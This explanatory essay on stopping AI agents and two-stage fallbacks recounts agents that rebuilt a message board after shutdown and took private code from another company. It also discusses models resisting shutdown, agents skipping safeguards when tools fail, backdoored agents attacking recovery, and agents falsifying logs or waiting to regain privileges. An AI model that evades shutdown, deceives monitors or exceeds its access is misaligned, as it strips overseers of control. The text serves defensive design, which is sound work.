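A model can carry a learned habit from one run to the next, and rebuilding a server can't remove it. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents were using the first message board, and agents running that model set up a new board after the server was rebuilt. Lu's examples of persistent state don't include learned habits. OpenAI eventually moved the model family's saved versions into restricted storage. For a company that uses someone else's model, the equivalent would be to ask, before giving the model a clean environment, whether it would behave the same way again.

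A verifier independent of the software that carried out the shutdown then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. This check is needed because, in the earlier tests of single runs, tools kept acting after a framework had reported a cancellation. In OpenAI's case, staff reported on 23 July that the whole model family had shut down, but another version stayed in use until 29 July. A verifier with an incomplete list of versions might have made the same mistake. Lu acknowledges this kind of limit and notes that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered.

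A model's withdrawal is easier to verify, because anyone can send the model a request and see whether it replies. This test doesn't show the state of customers' half-finished tasks, which nobody at the supplier can check.

Finally, people use the verifier's findings to decide whether work can resume. Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any persistent state that the new run will reuse. OpenAI restarted on 7 July after repairing known flaws, but the responsible leaders did not yet understand how the agents had been behaving. After the second stop, OpenAI began approving types of work separately, with conditions covering network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Anthropic's restart addressed the stated reason for the stop more directly, since the new classifier blocked the method that had worried the government, but this doesn't rule out other methods. Perez still sees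 the staged return as a useful model, because existing rules on stopping AI barely cover restarting it.

Even a perfect coordinated shutdown would have left much of the July damage in place. Agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and stopping them could not make that code private again. Lu accepts that shutdown can stop only what the evaluator still controls. If records are incomplete, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the dangerous part.

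Lu reports no test or implementation of coordinated shutdown. The two events support the choice of steps, but they can't show whether a controller could complete those steps before fast-moving agents started something new. In a fairly simple first trial, researchers could let simulated agents delegate tasks, create accounts, schedule jobs and set a trigger that responds to a lost signal, then order a stop and count what remains active.

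Such a trial should include a service that has to keep running, because the proposal is least settled for that case. Lu says that a trusted replacement must take over the service before the agent stops, but also that dangerous activity may require an immediate stop. Both requirements can apply when a misbehaving agent is managing a hospital's cooling system. The replacement therefore has to be ready before the emergency, with its own access to the equipment, so that the handover takes seconds.

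## When one stop is enough and when a second stage is worth its risk

A backup that can take over within seconds costs money to build and keep ready, and many agents can stop without one. The cases described so far differ in how much the first stop achieves and how much work remains afterward.

| Case | What the first stop secures | How long it holds | What it depends on | End state | Who takes the system there |
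|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | An end to the chain reaction, with the fuel still cooled | Until water or power runs out | Cooling, power and instruments | Subcritical reactor with stable long-term cooling | Plant operators |
| Refinery cracking unit | No new oil, and a barrier between air and vapour | Hours | Steam at the right pressure and a flow of purge gas | Solid plate in place, vessels empty and flushed | Operators and maintenance workers |
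| Driverless car | A stationary car | Minutes in a traffic lane, longer on a shoulder | Brakes, and other drivers who notice it | Car out of traffic, any injured person rescued | The car, remote staff or a recovery crew |
| Payment agent | No new charges | Until the first deadline, such as the expiry of an idempotency key | A gate that covers every tool, and a durable log | Every invoice either paid and recorded, or on someone's unpaid list | A recovery program, then a person |
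| Agents that broke into another company | No new commands from the agents | Unknown, because programs and accounts may remain | A complete list of runs, accounts and model versions | Rebuilt systems and new credentials, though stolen data stay stolen | Responders at both companies |
| Agent that summarises documents | No further output | Indefinitely | Nothing | The same as after the first stop | Nobody |

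The payment row assumes a gate outside the agent's framework, because the built-in stop controls that Khan tested didn't reliably prevent external effects. In most rows with a real second stage, a person or a separate system carries it out. The car is the exception, because it often drives itself out of the way.

### An illustrative decision rule

Once a system is in a controlled state, someone has to decide whether to move it on or leave it there. As an illustration, suppose a second stage pays when:

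h × T > D + p × M

Here h is the harm per hour while the system is held, and T is how many hours the hold would otherwise last. D is the harm from the transition itself, p is the chance that the transition is based on a wrong assessment of the system's state, and M is the harm if it is.

If h = €200, T = 12, D = €100 and M = €20,000, leaving the system alone costs €2,400. The transition costs €100, so it saves €2,300 before counting the risk of a mistake. Dividing that by €20,000 gives a break-even p of 11.5%, so the second stage saves money on average only if the chance of misjudging the state is lower than that.

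| Hours the hold would last | Break-even p | Net gain if p is 2% | Net gain if p is 10% | Net gain if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −€300 | −€1,900 | −€5,900 |
| 4 | 3.5% | €300 | −€1,300 | −€5,300 |
| 12 | 11.5% | €1,900 | €300 | −€3,700 |
| 48 | 47.5% | €9,100 | €7,500 | €3,500 |

If the hold would last only half an hour, even a perfect second stage gains nothing. At 48 hours, a procedure that is wrong nearly half the time is still worth using, but this depends heavily on M, the cost of a mistake. If M is €200,000, the break-even p at 48 hours falls below 5%.

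Operators can also use part of the hold to gather more information. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 15%, and the second stage isn't worth it at 12 hours. A ten-minute wait for the payment provider's records costs about €33. If the records lower that chance to 2%, the second stage gains about €1,870. The Cruise robotaxi moved off without such a check, while many of Waymo's cars waited at dark signals for confirmation they probably didn't need.

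The rule leaves out several factors. Harm rarely builds up at a steady rate. A security certificate, for example, causes no damage until it expires, then a lot at once. The hold may also fail before the T hours are up, which would strengthen the case for moving to the second stage. D covers a single transition, not the cost of building and rehearsing the procedure. If that costs €30,000 a year and each use gains the company €1,900, it needs about 16 interruptions a year to break even.

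Adding everything up in euros also hides who is harmed. A company may save money by moving quickly, while its customers are harmed by any mistake. And if the agent may have tampered with its records, nobody can sensibly estimate p.

### When an immediate halt is enough

Many other agents, like the read-only one that summarises documents, can stay stopped with almost no harm because they leave nothing unfinished in the outside world. An agent that edits a copy of software in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no access to real systems, can stop at any point, and the developer can delete the copy. An agent can also stop at any point if its work can safely be repeated, such as making small versions of 10,000 photographs, because running the job again produces the same files.

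The labels "test environment" and "read-only" need checking. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment, and a read-only agent may still hold a lock on a database.

Developers can sometimes change a task so that an immediate halt is enough. Perez proposes a delay before an agent's instruction takes irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Halting the agent is then enough if the bank drops any transfer that nobody confirms before the delay ends. If the bank releases the transfer automatically, someone still has to cancel it in time.

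A simple stop may also be easier to use under pressure. Pilots are required to break off an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a figure Perez cites. An operator who knows that a stop will set off a long and unfamiliar clean-up might hesitate even more. A well-tested second stage could reduce that hesitation by making an unnecessary stop less disruptive.

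### Fallbacks that make things worse

A second stage adds code that rarely runs, which is a common source of trouble. In Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. He uses "fallback" to mean a different way of achieving the same result after a failure, which is narrower than this subject requires.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. Each web server kept recent answers in a *cache*, a store of temporary copies, and if the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped, because they needed the same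 database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the display of shipping speeds.

Recovery programs for payment agents could fail in the same way. If a bank outage interrupts 5,000 agents and every recovery program requests records from the payment provider as soon as service returns, the requests could cause another outage. A test with one interrupted agent would not reveal the problem.

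Gabrielson argues that engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions that trigger a fallback, so bugs may go unnoticed for years. By then, the people who wrote the code have often forgotten how it works. He has found that money spent on making the main system more reliable usually achieves more than money spent on a fallback. He also prefers to report an error and let the program that made the request try again.

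Trying again is safe only if the failed request left no changes in place, and the company doesn't know whether that is true for customer 412. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. For example, an airport whose display boards fail has to write flight times on whiteboards, even if that works badly. He advises running an essential fallback as often as possible.

A company can follow this advice by running its recovery program after every payment run, including those that finish normally. On most nights the program should find nothing to fix. Any mismatch it reports is either a real error or a bug in the program, and the company learns about it before an emergency. This routine tests the program's checks but not its refunds, which the company would have to practice on test accounts.

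Attackers can also trigger a fallback on purpose. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. The tasks required a protective step before a sensitive action, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and the researchers made tools fail. When the fault hit the protective step, agents went ahead without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so someone who checked only the result would have seen a success.

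An attacker could make the scan fail without access to the agent. If the agent shares the scanning service's request limit with other programs, an attacker who controls one of them could use up the limit.

The remedy Ma and colleagues propose, ARGUS, keeps the protection requirements outside the agent and checks them again immediately before each sensitive action. In a separate test of 864 runs, all 97 violations occurred in the one-third of runs that had no such enforcement. A second stage needs similar checks. For example, a refund routine that runs after an emergency stop should still require the same approval as a normal refund. Ma and colleagues also hold that stopping is correct if no safe route remains or someone has withdrawn permission.

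*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents with hidden malicious behaviour that a trigger can activate. It recommends assuming that an attack will target the recovery mechanism itself. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that manage backups and no way to make backups expire in bulk. At least one backup copy should be offline or under separate administration.

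### Should a misbehaving agent tidy up?

An operator who stops an agent for making suspicious payments has good reason not to give it time or permissions to clean up. The agent could use them to make more payments, delete records or pass work to another agent, and an instruction to finish safely would make these actions look legitimate. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments. Cleanup is risky even when an agent isn't resisting, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will clean up according to the same misunderstanding.

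Some designs nevertheless leave the clean-up to the agent. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent checks the situation against a set of plain-language rules after using a tool. One rule covers copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent finds such a copy, it deletes it, checks that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans. Xiao and colleagues tested agents that write code, operate computers or act in physical or simulated surroundings. Detection, repair and prevention of repeats each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

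This is good evidence that an agent can repair its own honest mistakes, for which it already has the tools and context. But the same agent decides whether anything has gone wrong and carries out the repair, so an agent that copied the file deliberately could report that all was well. It could also send the file elsewhere and then delete the copy, which would look like a successful repair and remove part of the evidence.

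A two-tier fallback can avoid this problem because the second stage doesn't need the agent. The operator can cut the agent off at once and leave the rest to a person or a separate, simpler program.

A clean-up routine has to be separate from the agent's own exit, because a crash during that exit can prevent the routine from running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, records a case in which the program stopped correctly but then crashed on exit, skipping the steps meant to run at the end of the session.

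A separate program also starts with none of the agent's knowledge. For the second stage it needs to know:

- the exact requests the agent sent, with their identifiers
- how to find out from each outside service what happened, and how long a request can remain in transit
- which actions it may take, and who has to approve each one
- what else has used the agent's work, such as a delivery released by a payment
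- the next deadline, and whom to call if it can't finish in time

The requests have to be exact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent restored from a checkpoint may reconstruct a request slightly differently, and the service may then treat it as new. It also cites research on five frameworks in which faulty rollbacks led to double payments, unauthorised mail forwarding and skipped malware checks.

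If the operator suspects misbehaviour, the program can't trust the agent's log on its own, because an agent that had paid a fraudulent supplier could log the payment as failed so that the program sent it again. The program should compare the log with the bank's records and pass any mismatch to a person. Keeping the log where the agent can add entries but not change them also helps, although the agent could still add a false entry.

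The list of what else used the agent's work will often be incomplete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves as they work, notes that a rollback repairs only the affected items someone has found. It recommends isolating suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

A simple program suits payments because there are few possible outcomes and the provider keeps its own records. It works much less well for open-ended tasks. If an agent is halfway through reorganising a company's shared files according to its own plan, no fixed rule can determine where the remaining folders belong. The company can restore a backup and lose the day's other changes, or ask a person to sort it out while everyone waits. If a task is too complicated for a simple program and too urgent to wait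 for a person, the operator has no good way to complete it without the agent, which is a reason to limit what the agent may start.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Vincent Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the AI's own primary goal, an idea Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also explored. Useful work is only a secondary goal, which the AI pursues because it can't reach the off switch.

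In Conitzer's design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying ability can get out and switch itself off. For example, if developers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can tell the AI that visiting a particular web page will shut it down. An AI that gained such access would use it to visit the page.

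Conitzer wants the AI to shut itself down "gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much". It shouldn't do great damage to switch itself off, or create other AIs to make sure it has succeeded. The shutdown should be quick because an AI that delayed might spend the time rearranging the world to suit its plan.

An AI could send charge 412 and switch itself off a moment later, leaving the customer's payment unrecorded, and its shutdown would still be graceful and quick in Conitzer's sense. For a half-finished task, this kind of shutdown is an immediate halt, so someone else would still have to provide the second stage.

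He also gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerously capable AI. It treats an AI's abilities as a list of scores. For every dangerous list *c*, it assumes that there is a lower list *a* for which four things are true:

1. Any AI with abilities at or above *a* can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will try an AI with abilities *b*, somewhere between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
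3. That AI will immediately get out and press the off switch.
4. The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The conclusion follows because the AI at *b* switches itself off and development ends before anyone reaches *c*. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and presents the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. For the proof to apply, developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities could not jump from harmless to dangerous.

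The AI would also have to pursue its goals in the intended order. If it had been trained to complete every objective, it might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process. Perez objects most to the fourth assumption, because no engineer can guarantee that developers will stop. Conitzer shares this worry and suggests that developers may instead keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI resumes work.

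Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that works well for a long time and then finds a way to switch itself off. They could return to an older model, but if a widely publicised discovery had made the shutdown possible, the older model might use it too. A hospital would then need a fallback without AI. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during such an interruption, for example enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

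### Matching the fallback to the cause

How much an agent may do after a stop should depend on why it stopped.

| Cause | Examples | What the agent may do | Who carries out the second stage | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign interruption | Planned maintenance, a lost connection | Save its progress, and finish or cancel the current step | The agent, with outside checks | Someone confirms that the task and permissions are still valid |
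| Fault | A crash, a wrong price, a broken tool | Report what it did and suggest repairs | A recovery program, then a person | Someone fixes and tests the cause |
| Suspected misbehaviour | Unexplained payments, altered records | Nothing | Investigators and a separate program, with access the agent doesn't share | New credentials, a rebuild from a trusted copy and a gradual return of permissions |

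After a benign interruption, the agent needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a stop that closed an open approval request. The software then sent the model a message saying that someone had denied the request and that the model should not retry. An agent that resumed with this message would drop the action even though nobody had refused it.

For suspected misbehaviour, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends first revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing connections, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. Operators can do this before they know what went wrong. Investigators then preserve logs stored elsewhere and examine the agent's instructions, tools and memory as well as the model, because the cause may lie in any of them.

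In the first few minutes, an operator often can't tell which kind of interruption it is. A failed scan, for example, may be an ordinary fault or the work of an attacker. The safer default is to remove the agent's permissions after any unexplained stop and restore them if the cause turns out to be harmless. Leaving them in place is harder to correct, because the agent may delete evidence or send money before anyone becomes suspicious. Removing them will make some harmless jobs wait longer than necessary, which is acceptable where the delay matters little. Where it matters more, the separate program has to keep essential work going in the meantime.

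Restoring permissions needs similar care. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that responds to a detected attack by returning to a checkpoint and lowering the agent's privileges. It then raises them one level after a run of safe actions, for example five. That may be enough for an agent misled by one malicious document, but a patient agent could behave safely until it regained its privileges, just as it could wait for a risk score to fade. After suspected misbehaviour, operators should therefore replace the credentials, verify the access rules and run a limited trial before they start restoring network and messaging access.
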